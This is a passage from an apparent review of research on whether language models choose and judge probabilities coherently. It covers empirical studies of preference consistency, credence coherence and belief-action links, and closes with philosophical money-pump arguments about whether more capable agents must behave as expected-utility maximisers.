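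The pass mark is strict for an agent whose preferences are real but noisy. Suppose its true probability of choosing the ladder statement rises by 10 percentage points at each step, from 20 to 80 per cent. With 20 independent trials per step, chance alone would produce at least one dip in the observed rate more than 70 per cent of the time. Chance probably mattered less in this experiment, because Ajayi and colleagues set the models' randomness to its minimum and most choice rates were close to 0 or 100 per cent.

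But rates like those have the opposite problem, because a flat line also passes. A model that chooses the rival over all seven steps, for example, never shows a dip. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, but its curves were also notably flat. With reasoning on, its choices showed a statistically reliable trend along the ladder in only 58 per cent of cases, compared with an average of 77 per cent across all the set-ups. Its lead may therefore be partly due to choices that did not depend on the step.

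Subject matter made a large difference. With reasoning on, models passed 89 per cent of the time on ladders about life and species, but only 43 per cent on religion and 39 per cent on personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training text. If so, it is hard to choose a fair comparison with people, because a crowd with conflicting views on religion would fail the same test even if each person in it was consistent.

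### Prices that do not add up

Some software now asks a language model how much a user would pay for things, then uses the answers to choose for the user. Ford and colleagues tested whether such answers are consistent with each other. They gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, a short description of a person's preferences and asked two kinds of question about flights, flats and hotel rooms. The first was the most the person would pay for an item. The second was how much the price of one of two offers would have to change for the person to have no preference between them.

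Suppose a model answers that a traveller would pay at most $300 for flight A, which costs $220, and at most $450 for flight B, which costs $360. Flight A then leaves the traveller $80 better off and flight B leaves them $90 better off, so B's price could rise by $10 before the two were equally good. If the model answers $40 when asked directly how much B's price could rise before that point, no single pair of values for the flights fits all its answers.

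Ford and colleagues repeated each question 15 times and compared the averages, so the mismatches are not mainly due to random variation between answers. For five of the six models, they could reject a single utility function in all nine combinations of product and personal description. The best-fitting function was off by 1.6 to 6.1 per cent of the price for flights and flats, and by 19 to 45 per cent for hotels. In 6 of 48 comparisons, the two kinds of question led Claude Opus 4.8 to favour different offers.

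The size of the errors matters as well as the number of rejections. For the sixth model, Qwen 3.6, Ford and colleagues could reject a single function in only four of nine combinations, but the model had the largest error of all on hotels. Its answers probably varied more from one call to the next, which makes a real inconsistency harder to detect.

Two features of the design limit what the results show about preferences. The models were estimating what somebody else would pay, so their answers could be inconsistent even if they had stable preferences of their own. The calculation also assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the traveller at every price, and someone on a tight budget might have good reasons to violate that assumption. But software that turns the answers into a utility function makes the same assumption, so inconsistent answers are a direct problem for it.

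### Do the preferences affect anything else?

A model might rank outcomes consistently when asked to and ignore the ranking the rest of the time. Mazeika and colleagues found that the rankings partly carry over to open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. They compared the answers with utilities they had fitted earlier, and the largest models named their highest-utility option a little over 60 per cent of the time.

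In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) set a harder test. They fitted utilities to seven models' choices between outcomes, such as saving the lives of people of a given nationality. The utilities correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices not used in the fitting. They then asked each model to write competition entries, which were essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. The prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. One version of the prompt named an outcome the model had ranked high, and the other named one it had ranked low. Other language models, which did not see the promise, judged which of the two entries was better.

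The entries written for a high-ranked outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Promising a preferred outcome also worked no better than promising nothing.

A plea stressing the importance of the competition raised the win rate to 76.8 per cent, so the models' failure to improve for a prize can't be explained by their already doing their best. A stronger defence of the fitted utilities is that the high-ranked and low-ranked outcomes may have been too alike, since both usually involved saving lives. Quality did fall when the promised outcome was plainly harmful, and those entries won only 40.5 per cent of the time. Even so, a model that cared about an outcome and could raise its chances by writing better should have written better than it did for no prize. The 94 per cent figure is good evidence of a stable pattern in answers to one kind of question, but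 little evidence that the pattern guides other behaviour.

Models' general principles are also a poor guide to their choices in specific cases. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, asked models 23 questions about principles, each in ten wordings, and then posed specific cases. The share of answers that followed a given principle changed from the general questions to the specific cases by 37 percentage points on average for GPT-4.1 and by 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

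Some of these changes are not contradictions. Gu and colleagues asked the model whether people put attractiveness before money when choosing partners, and in the matching case asked it to choose between two partners itself. Its own choice can differ from its view of people in general without contradicting it. In another pair, the general question was whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, but one of the cases involved sacrificing two. Someone might reasonably accept the first trade and refuse the second. Gu and colleagues therefore measured sensitivity to context, only part of which is inconsistency.

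### Which human patterns do models share?

Tak and colleagues also ran classic experiments from behavioural economics, mainly on Qwen3-4B, a small model, with reasoning turned on. It accepted gambles almost exactly when their average payout exceeded the certain alternative, and it took stated probabilities nearly at face value. It showed little loss aversion when offered coin flips with gains and losses of $5 to $14. In all these respects, its choices fit expected utility theory more closely than people's do.

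Most of the models that Tak and colleagues tested, however, were more averse to ambiguity than people are. They chose an urn with known odds over an unknown one nearly every time, whereas people on average avoid unknown odds only mildly in budget experiments. This does not by itself violate expected utility because, unlike Ellsberg's bets, these all paid out on red. An agent that thinks the unknown urn is half red is indifferent between the urns and may choose either.

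The *endowment effect* is people's tendency to ask more for something they own than they would pay to acquire it. Qwen3-4B showed the reverse, asking less to sell something than it would pay to buy it, and other reasoning models showed similar trends. Tak and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful makes them quote generous prices. For an agent that trades, the reversed effect is worse than the human bias. A person who asks $6 for a mug but would pay only $4 for it misses some trades, whereas an agent that sells the mug at $4 and buys it back at $6 loses $2 each time, like the victim of a money pump.

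| Pattern common in people | What researchers found in models |
|---|---|
| Risk aversion | In all twelve models without reasoning; almost none in Qwen3-4B with reasoning |
| Overweighting small chances | Almost none in Qwen3-4B with reasoning |
| Loss aversion | Little in Qwen3-4B with reasoning |
| Ambiguity aversion | Near-total in most models Tak and colleagues tested |
| Endowment effect | Reversed |
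| Discounting the near future most steeply | Present in GPT-4o |
| Wanting more compensation for a longer wait | Reversed in Qwen3-4B; present in Qwen3-8B |

Mazeika and colleagues got the GPT-4o result by asking the model to choose between $1,000 now and larger sums later. People who discount in this way may prefer $1,100 in thirteen months to $1,000 in twelve, then switch to the $1,000 when the twelve months are up. This human pattern persisted in larger models, and it fitted their choices better than the constant discount rate of economics textbooks.

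### Roles and emotions

Prompts often assign a model a role, and the effect depends on what the role implies about the choice. Chen and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to act as a young child, an elderly person, a man or a woman, and as people of different education and ethnicity. Its consistency scores hardly changed, although scores differed between groups in their human sample. Zhou and Ackerman saw more effect from a role that implies effort. Entries by a model told to act as a "world-class" writer or translator beat those by a model told to act as a "skilled" one 61.2 per cent of the time.

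Emotional roles changed choices far more. When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to act afraid, it almost never gambled, however good the odds. When they told it to act angry, it gambled more, even when the certain payment was worth more on average. Fear and anger shift people's choices in the same directions, but by less. In its written reasoning, the model treated the emotion as part of the instructions and worked out what a frightened person ought to choose, which may explain why the effect was so extreme. Tak and colleagues also induced emotions by altering the model's internal activity, which produced smaller, more human-like shifts, but less reliably. Both methods slightly reduced the model's compliance with the four axioms.

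For an ordinary user, this means that a model's attitude to risk may depend on a sentence in the prompt that is unrelated to the gamble. Angry people also take more risks than calm ones, but nobody can switch a person's mood just by typing a sentence.

### Why the studies disagree

The high scores come mostly from problems that can be solved by calculation, such as dividing points at stated prices or comparing gambles for small amounts of money. Reasoning helps most with these because the model can write out the arithmetic. It added little on religion or personal freedom, where there is nothing to calculate. With reasoning, GPT-5.4's pass rate rose only from 7 to 10 per cent on ladders about religion, but from 56 to 90 per cent on those about life and species.

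Consistency also looks higher within one kind of question than across two. Mazeika and colleagues' utilities and Zhou and Ackerman's 94 per cent each came from a single kind of question. Ford and colleagues found their largest disagreements when they compared answers to two kinds. They found fewer when they compared answers to the second kind with one another, checking whether the price change between two offers matched the sum of the changes along a chain of offers linking them.

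Averaging over repeated answers also matters, because a user usually asks only once. Zhou and Ackerman's results make it doubtful that larger imaginary prizes would have made the models more careful.

Models have chosen more consistently than the average person when given clear amounts and probabilities in a familiar format, and reasoning has brought some of them close to maximising expected money. GPT-3.5 lost that advantage when the wording was unfamiliar. These studies don't allow a comparison with people for loosely described outcomes or for estimates of what someone would pay, because Ajayi and colleagues and Ford and colleagues tested only models. People's stated prices also depend on how an interviewer asks for them, and Ford and colleagues propose asking people the same questions to find out whether people or models are less consistent. The newest models tested, Claude Opus 4.8 and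 GPT-5.5, were no longer the most capable by the end of 2026.

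## Are AI models' beliefs coherent, and do they act on them?

To maximise expected utility, an agent needs coherent credences and choices that follow from them. A language model could fail at either. It might put a patient's chance of kidney disease at 40 per cent and the chance of no kidney disease at 70 per cent. Or it might give 40 and 60 per cent, then ignore both numbers when deciding whether to order a test. The strongest recent models do fairly well on both counts, but some weaker ones are incoherent in ways that persist when they are asked again.

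### Stated probabilities in earlier models

A day that is rainy or cold is either rainy, or cold but not rainy, so the probabilities of those two cases must add up to the probability of "rainy or cold". In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models to estimate such probabilities, one at a time, for 24 pairs of events. Sums like this one tended to be too high.

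Zhu and Griffiths favour an explanation that comes from research on people. On this account, someone judging a probability combines a little evidence with a prior expectation that probabilities are close to one half, which pulls every judgement towards one half. If each judgement moves a tenth of the way there, credences of 0.4 for rainy, 0.2 for cold but not rainy and 0.6 for rainy or cold become 0.41, 0.23 and 0.59. The first two should add up to the third, but they now add up to 0.64. In some other combinations of probabilities the pulls cancel out, and people's errors nearly vanish. The errors of all four models followed the same pattern. Larger models made smaller errors, but none was fully coherent. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that random error in each judgement could produce much the same results.

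In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) checked language models' forecasts of real events against ten consistency rules. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1, and rewording a question must not change the answer. A model failed a check if its inconsistency was at least as exploitable as giving an event a probability of 0.5 and its opposite 0.6. On questions from prediction markets, OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed 58 per cent of the checks on opposites and 56 per cent of those on rewording.

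More consistent models also tended to forecast better, but the strength of this relationship depended on which probability rule was used to test consistency. On questions drawn from news articles, the correlation between inconsistency and forecasting error was about 0.7 for a rule on conditional probabilities and close to zero for the law of total probability.

### Seven models and the law of total probability

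The law of total probability relates a credence in some event X to credences about an unknown that affects it:

P(X) = Σ_z P(z) × P(X | z)

Here z is a possible state of the unknown, P(z) is the credence in that state, and P(X | z) is how likely X would be in that state. In the earlier weather bulletin example, X is rain and z is whether the bulletin is good or bad.

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested whether seven recent models obey this law when they have to infer an unknown from evidence. The research organisation LawZero is developing an AI system that would make predictions instead of pursuing goals, and its training penalises inconsistent probabilities. Potash wanted to know how consistent models are without such training. Each model answered the same 1,590 prompts.

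One item asks whether a textile plant will close by the end of the year. The model is told that 30 per cent of such claims are true, and that careful news sources are right 85 per cent of the time and careless ones 55 per cent. It is also given the sources' track records and three current reports, two of which say the plant will stay open. It is not told whether one source, the Vigoum Gazette, is careful.

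| Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Will the plant close? | 0.307 |
| Is the Gazette careful? | 0.258 |
| Is the Gazette careless? | 0.742 |
| Will the plant close, if the Gazette is careful? | 0.114 |
| Will the plant close, if the Gazette is careless? | 0.374 |

The last four answers determine the first, since 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash asked each question in a separate conversation, so a model could not see its earlier answers and make the later ones match.

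The test compares the model's direct answer with the figure its other answers imply, whether or not any of them is correct. Potash measures the gap in log-odds, which are ln(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p. On this scale, moving from 1 to 2 per cent counts as much as moving from 33 to 50 per cent. If a model answered the last four questions correctly but gave the plant a 0.35 chance of closing, the gap would be about 0.20. Near 50 per cent, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

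A gap might arise only because a model's answers vary with the wording, so Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings. If a model's gaps on one item are +0.3, −0.2 and −0.1, they average zero, so the model is unstable but doesn't lean in either direction. Gaps of +0.2, +0.3 and +0.4 average 0.3, which suggests an inconsistency that persists across wordings.

Averaging three answers leaves a third of the noise variance, so Potash subtracts that third before calculating the *persistent gap*. If every item produced the second set of gaps, the noise variance would be 0.01 and the persistent gap would be √(0.3² − 0.01/3), or about 0.29.

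| Model | Average gap (log-odds) | Average gap (percentage points) | Persistent gap (log-odds) | Persistent gap clearly above zero? | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 1.5 | 0.08 | Yes | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 1.9 | 0.00 | No | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 2.1 | 0.27 | Yes | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 3.0 | 0.21 | No | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 3.5 | 0.28 | Yes | 4,400 |
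| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 4.9 | 0.11 | No | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 6.1 | 0.35 | Yes | 1,100 |

The difference between GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 could easily be due to chance, but both were significantly more coherent than the bottom three. DeepSeek's persistent gap is larger than its average gap because the persistent measure gives extra weight to large gaps, and DeepSeek was almost exact on most items and far off on a few.

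Gemini and GLM have the same average gap, but for different reasons. GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so a user could reduce them by asking several times and averaging the answers. Gemini's answers varied about as much, but around nonzero values, so averaging would leave much of the inconsistency. A fixed correction wouldn't remove it either, because the direction of the gap differed from item to item.

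All seven models were nearly perfect on the simpler items when the prompt stated every probability. They did worst when a claim had several linked parts and the prompt used words like "usually" instead of numbers. On these items, the average gap was 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.23 for Claude Opus 5.5, 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. The headline figure of 0.08 would therefore have been higher if the test had used harder items.

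A few items asked about the effect of an intervention, and one of them shows that a model can answer the parts of a problem correctly and still get the overall answer wrong. The item described batteries from two production lines. Technicians had mostly used slow charging on the line whose slow-charged batteries more often kept their capacity. When asked how likely a random battery was to keep its capacity if charged slowly, DeepSeek answered 0.6735, the success rate among batteries that technicians had charged slowly. The correct answer was 0.605, which follows from DeepSeek's own answers about the two lines.

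Within each model, larger gaps went with larger errors in the direct answer, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. When the gap exceeded 0.5, the average error was roughly two to five times as large as when the gap was 0.1 or less. This is partly arithmetic, since two answers that are far apart can't both be nearly right. The gap is still a useful warning sign when nobody knows the right answer.

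The gap between a model's two figures doesn't show which one to trust. When the figures disagreed widely, the one implied by the model's other answers was closer to the truth 64 per cent of the time for Gemini, but only 28 per cent of the time for Haiku. The gap is also not a reliable way to rank models by accuracy. Gemini and GLM had equal average gaps, but Gemini's average error was 0.73 log-odds and GLM's was 0.41.

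Potash found that longer reasoning did not make models more coherent. The two most coherent models wrote the least, and when a model reasoned at different lengths about three wordings of the same question, longer reasoning did not narrow the gap. Tak and colleagues found that models followed the axioms more often with reasoning on than off. The two results are compatible because Potash never switched reasoning off, and some reasoning may help with a calculation even if more does not.

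The estimates of persistent gaps come from only 57 items and are imprecise. Potash also didn't test any people, so these scores can't show whether the models are more coherent than people are.

### Do choices follow from beliefs?

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder tested whether nine models' choices follow from their beliefs. They used 500 cases from each of three areas. In medicine, the question was whether a person had chronic kidney disease. In Werewolf, a game with hidden roles, it was whether a given player was a werewolf. In social science, it was which of two experimental conditions would produce the higher average result.

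For each case, the researchers asked a model for 16 separate answers. Three were probability judgements, given as a number, a range or a phrase such as "somewhat likely". The other thirteen were decisions, such as whether to screen the patient or accept a bet.

Smolin and Wilder then supposed that a single number z, the model's degree of belief in that case, lies behind all 16 answers. For each decision they fitted the equation

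log-odds of acting = α + β × log-odds of z

with β above zero, so that a stronger belief always makes action more likely. The values of α and β together fix the belief at which the model is as likely to act as not. In new cases, they inferred z from the three probability judgements and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, then did the reverse.

For the most capable models, these predictions put 80 to 95 per cent of pairs of cases in the right order, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and explained 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. Less capable models were much less predictable. Replacing z with two numbers did not improve the predictions, so one degree of belief seems enough. In the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers together.

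A model could do well on this test while misusing its own probabilities. If it accepted bets only on events to which it gave a probability of at least 60 per cent, whatever the odds, z would still predict its bets. Smolin and Wilder therefore compared the probability at which each model switched to acting with the threshold its instructions implied.

Suppose a model estimates that a patient has a 0.4 chance of kidney disease. It should screen the patient if told to screen anyone whose chance is above one third, or if told that missing a case is twice as bad as screening a healthy person. It should also accept a bet that wins 2 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 otherwise, since the bet is worth 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 points on average. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept the bet than to screen under the other two instructions. Dislike of risk could justify some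 of these differences. They were largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model in this comparison.

A model's belief can shift while it reasons. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about each case five separate times, and asked for a probability five times after each passage of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers for a given case came from differences between the passages. Two runs of the same model on the same facts can therefore reach different beliefs, and a stated probability best predicts a decision when the probability and the decision follow the same reasoning. This raises the question of whether the model or the particular run holds the belief.

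*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang et al., 2026) tests whether a model's decisions use information that its stated probabilities leave out. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 0.3 chance of heart disease, then diagnoses 20 with it and clears the other 80. If the 0.3 reflected all the relevant information the model had gathered from their records, the 20 should be no more likely to have the disease than the 80. If half of the 20 have it but only a quarter of the 80 do, the model used information in its diagnoses that the 0.3 left out.

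This test requires no assumption about the model's utilities. Yamin and colleagues ran it on GPT-5 at two reasoning levels, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, using four medical tasks. The models failed it in all 16 combinations of model and task.

Most of the failures were small. Adding the model's decision to its stated probability reduced a statistical program's error in predicting the illness by an average of 5 to 6 per cent for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and 15 per cent for Llama. In a second test, Yamin and colleagues checked whether choices moved consistently in one direction as the stated probability rose. They clearly did in 9 of the 16 combinations and clearly did not in only one, Llama on childhood fevers.

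These results fit those of Smolin and Wilder, who found that a capable model's stated probability reflects most, but not all, of what guides its decisions. Yamin and colleagues also tested whether the models' probabilities were coherent by checking them against the law of total probability. The models were usually far less consistent than a simple statistical program, and those that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this one.

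Neither study tested people. Economists have often checked whether people's choices follow from the probabilities they state, but those experiments usually assume that people want more money. Yamin and colleagues made no such assumption about models, so their results can't be compared directly with the human ones.

### Can training make beliefs more coherent?

An agent also needs to revise its credences correctly when it learns something. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested this with a simulated traveller who chooses among three flights in each of five rounds. The model recommends a flight, sees which one the traveller wanted, and has to infer the traveller's preferences.

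The researchers compared the models with the Bayesian Assistant, a program that starts by treating all 624 possible sets of preferences as equally likely and applies Bayes' theorem after each choice the traveller makes. If the traveller pays $750 for a short direct flight when a slow one costs $100, the program rules out sets of preferences that put price first. Untrained models tend not to learn this way. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, they often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option.

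Qiu and colleagues then trained versions of three small models. One version of each learned from examples of an assistant that always recommended the right flight, and another from examples of the Bayesian Assistant, including its wrong guesses. The table shows how often each chooser picked the traveller's preferred flight from new sets of three.

| Chooser | After one round | After five rounds |
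|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 33% | 33% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B, untrained | 37% | 37% |
| Llama 3 70B, the best untrained model | 45% | 58% |
| Gemma 2 9B, taught with right answers | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B, taught with Bayesian guesses | 57% | 76% |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |

People learned more from the traveller's choices than most untrained models did, although people saw only 48 of the 624 kinds of traveller. The trained Gemma did far better than people. Training on the Bayesian guesses probably worked better than training on the right answers because, early on, the right answer often depends on preferences that nobody could yet infer. A model trained to give that answer learns to be more certain than the evidence allows.

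Although the training had covered only flights, the skill carried over to recommending hotels and to shopping for real products online. But all three tasks involve inferring a customer's tastes from their choices. A harder test would be whether the same training helps a model update its credences about a disease or a faulty pump.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained models to forecast. They generated about 52,000 questions from news reports, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine. The model gave an answer and a probability q that the answer was right. It scored 1 − (1 − q)² if it was right and −q² if it was wrong. If the true chance of being right is p, the average score is 2pq − q², which is highest when q equals p. For example, a model that is right 30 per cent of the time would average 0.09 if it gave q as 0.3,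 but −0.27 if it gave q as 0.9. They also rewarded correct answers separately, because this score alone discouraged the model from exploring possible answers to hard questions.

The training made an 8-billion-parameter model more accurate and better calibrated. It also made the model much more consistent on the checks that Paleka and colleagues designed for long-range forecasts, although Andrews points out that the training did not target consistency. This makes sense because actual frequencies obey the laws of probability, so forecasts close enough to them must nearly obey those laws too.

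Researchers can also train for coherence directly. *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (Betz and Richardson, 2023) found that small models gradually became more coherent when trained on text they had generated themselves.

Making a model's forecasts more consistent does not necessarily make them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted the forecasts of GPT-4o mini to remove particular inconsistencies. The forecasts became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but they did not reliably become more consistent on other rules or more accurate. The experiment was small and involved no training, but training that rewarded only consistency could have a similar problem.

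## Does greater capability push agents towards expected-utility maximisation?

The results so far describe particular models, and newer ones have already replaced most of them. Some AI researchers think they can predict the behaviour of much more capable agents without testing any. Their argument is partly right, but it supports a much weaker conclusion than the one they draw. They reason that an agent that violates the axioms can end up paying money and getting nothing in return, and that a capable agent will not let this happen, so capable agents will act as if they maximise expected utility.

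### The argument from exploitation

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the argument in 2007 and 2008. He gave the example of someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose. This person would keep taking taxis from one city to the next, because they would always prefer another city to the one they were in. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the risks of advanced AI, developed the argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, published on Arbital.

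An agent can lose through inconsistency even when nobody is trying to exploit it. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a hospital administrator wants only to save as many lives as possible from a fixed budget. The administrator pays $1 million for a liver transplant that saves one child, and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people. Buying the machine instead would save two more lives and leave $900,000 over. If no such switch can improve the administrator's spending, then (leaving aside purchases too big for the budget) the administrator must be acting as if every life had the same price, perhaps without ever thinking of a figure.

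The clearest version of the argument comes from a critic, Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*. In his reconstruction, a trader could inflict a sure loss on any agent that violates one of the four axioms. Developers will put enormous effort into making advanced systems competent, and competent systems do not accept sure losses. Such systems will therefore satisfy all four axioms, and by the representation theorem they will behave as if they maximise expected utility. Bales adds that this conclusion is useful only if it helps us predict what these systems will do. He rejects every step as it stands, but thinks weaker versions of the argument may survive.

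### Money pumps for agents that look ahead

An agent that foresees the whole series of offers can escape the basic money pump, so Gustafsson builds a version in which the payment comes first.

Suppose Omohundro's traveller is in San Francisco and a taxi driver announces three offers. The traveller can pay $1 now to make the driver go away. If the traveller refuses, the driver will offer a free ride to San Jose, and if the traveller refuses that too, a free ride to Berkeley. The traveller works backwards. At the last offer they would go to Berkeley, because they prefer it to San Francisco. Knowing this, they would accept the earlier ride to San Jose, because they prefer San Jose to Berkeley. The choice now is therefore between paying $1 to stay in San Francisco and ending up in San Jose. They prefer San Francisco, so they pay, although they could have stayed for nothing by refusing all three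 offers.

A similar money pump works against agents that violate independence. Consider an agent that prefers $1 million for certain to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, but prefers a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. A coin is tossed, and on heads the agent gets nothing. On tails it gets $1 million if a switch is set to A, or a 90 per cent chance of $5 million if the switch is set to B. Before the toss the agent wants the switch at B, but after tails it wants the switch at A.

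In Yudkowsky's version, the switch starts at A. The agent pays a penny to move it to B and, if the coin lands tails, another penny to move it back. An agent with foresight would not pay the first penny. In Gustafsson's pump, the switch starts at B, and the agent can pay a penny to lock it there. The agent knows that if it refuses, it will move the switch to A after tails, which leaves it with a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. It prefers a 45 per cent chance of $5 million minus a penny, so it pays, even though it could have had the same gamble for free by leaving the switch alone.

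These two money pumps work against strict cycles and direct reversals, but transitivity also forbids subtler patterns. Someone might be indifferent between one lump of sugar in their coffee and two, and between two and three, yet prefer three lumps to one. To show that this is irrational, Gustafsson needs further assumptions, including completeness. The argument for the full-strength version of independence also needs completeness. If the case for completeness fails, money pumps still count against cycles and the typical choices in Allais's problem, but they no longer establish all the axioms that the theorem requires.

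Violating Continuity does not expose an agent to a money pump. Gustafsson gives the example of someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and either to sudden death, but would not accept any risk of death, however small, for the second bar. Such a person will pay a penny to remove a risk of death, whether it is one in ten, one in a million or one in a trillion. The penny always buys something, though paying it may look foolish. In the rare case where the risk would have come true, the person who paid is better off. A money pump has to leave its victim worse off whatever happens, so Gustafsson calls this argument only almost a money pump.

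Bales doubts that capable systems would avoid even this near-exploitation. A system built to promote wellbeing might treat the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, and so pay a fixed sum to remove any chance of it. If a swindler then promised it an infinite benefit for £100, the system would have to consider whether paying a probable liar was the best way to pursue such a benefit, which it usually wouldn't be. Some authors want machines to violate continuity. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), for example, defends utilities on which no amount of one good makes up for the loss of another. Mathematicians already have workable models of agents without continuity. Bales also thinks it is reasonable to keep the axiom as a simplification, as long as people remember that it is one.

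### An agent that cannot rank its options

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) disputes the argument's first step, that every violation of the axioms exposes an agent to losses. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not involve losses, so this claim needs a separate proof. Thornley denies that it holds for violations of completeness.

Suppose an agent has won a free trip to Austin (A). It prefers A to the same trip with a $1 fee (A-minus), but it cannot rank either against a free trip to Boston (B). This differs from indifference, because an agent indifferent between A and B would prefer B to A-minus. If a trader offers to swap A for B, the agent may well accept, since it does not prefer A to B. If the trader then offers to swap B for A-minus, the agent may accept for the same reason. It would then have the same Austin trip but be a dollar poorer.

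Thornley's remedy is a rule that the agent must never settle on an option worse than one it turned down earlier. The agent turned down A when it took B, and A-minus is worse than A, so it refuses the second swap and goes to Boston. The rule requires little beyond a memory of past offers. If the agent's strict preferences are transitive, the rule only settles cases that those preferences leave open, so it never makes the agent take something it likes less than another available option.

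Gustafsson also thinks the two-swap scheme is weak, because the agent may simply keep Boston, which does the trader no good. His own pump for completeness is meant to force the payment. The agent again starts with the free trip to Austin, and the trader makes these offers in order until it accepts one:

| Offer | What the agent gets if it accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 | Austin with a $1 fee |
| 2 | Austin with a $2 fee |
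| 3 | Boston, free |
| 4 | Boston with a $1 fee |
| Refuses all four | Austin, free |

At offer 4 the agent has no preference between free Austin and Boston with a fee, so it might take Boston with a fee. Refusing offer 3 therefore risks something worse than free Boston and cannot lead to anything the agent likes better, so a cautious agent would accept offer 3. At offer 2 it would then be choosing between Austin with a $2 fee and free Boston. It can't rank those either, so it might pay the $2, and it pays $1 at the start to avoid that risk.

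An agent that follows Thornley's rule avoids this money pump too. If it has refused free Boston, it will not pay a fee for Boston, and if it has refused to pay $1 for Austin, it will not pay $2. It knows this in advance, so refusing the first offer leads to one free trip or the other.

Gustafsson objects that nothing could justify the rule. At offer 4, free Boston is gone, and its loss is a sunk cost. Only the options still available should matter, and the agent does not prefer either of them. This will persuade someone who thinks rational choice should ignore the past, but it matters much less for predicting how machines will behave. Gustafsson's argument, if it succeeds, shows that an agent with incomplete preferences can lose money without choosing irrationally. Thornley needs only the possibility of an agent that does not lose money, and a programmer could build one whether or not its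 rule can be justified.

A more damaging reply is that such an agent may act as if its preferences were complete. In the two-swap case it chose Boston over Austin, then Boston over Austin with a fee, as an agent that preferred Boston would. As it turns down more options, the rule settles more of its later choices. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds if we only want to model an agent's behaviour, even if Thornley is right about how the agent decides.

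The resemblance is much weaker across separate runs. Suppose the agent tosses a coin whenever its preferences don't settle a choice, and a tester restarts it many times with its memory wiped. It will pick Boston about half the time, whether the alternative is free Austin or Austin with a fee, but it will always pick free Austin over Austin with a fee. No single complete ranking of the three trips produces this pattern. If the agent were indifferent between Boston and free Austin, it would always choose Boston over Austin with a fee. The tester could still describe the agent as drawing a complete ranking at random at the start of each run. Thornley's point may therefore make little difference to predicting a single run, but it could make a large difference to predicting a thousand copies of the same model.

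The 2025 defence of incomplete preferences treats an agent that cannot compare some options as having several utility functions at once. It points out that the data developers use to align AI systems come from people who had to pick one of two answers, with no way to say the two were incomparable. It argues that under those conditions even a fully rational chooser can look like one that makes mistakes. If so, some of the completeness in a model's answers may come from the form of the question rather than from pressure to avoid losses. That would apply to Mazeika and colleagues' study, which accepted only A or B as an answer.

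### Must a capable agent avoid every sure loss?

Even if there were a money pump against violations of every axiom, competent systems might not avoid them all. Gustafsson and Bales disagree here mainly because they have different aims. Gustafsson holds that rationality cannot depend on luck, so a preference that would lead to a sure loss in some possible situation is irrational even if that situation never arises. Bales wants to know what developers will build, and they have no reason to prevent a loss that never happens.

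To exploit an agent's preferences, a trader must know what they are, want to exploit them, and have the necessary goods. An agent with cyclic preferences about a rare mineral is safe from anyone who has none of the mineral. Satisfying the axioms also gives an agent little protection from people who want to exploit it. Fraudsters can still exploit an expected-utility maximiser by giving it false information, and professional investors can do so by knowing more than it does.

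Consistency also has drawbacks. Developers who put effort into removing preference cycles have less left for, say, teaching the system about financial markets. Calculating expected utilities over a detailed description of the world is intractable, and some researchers argue that behaving as if one had calculated them must be just as hard. Bales does not think this argument is decisive, because a system can approximate the ideal or use a coarser description of the world, though both options involve a trade-off.

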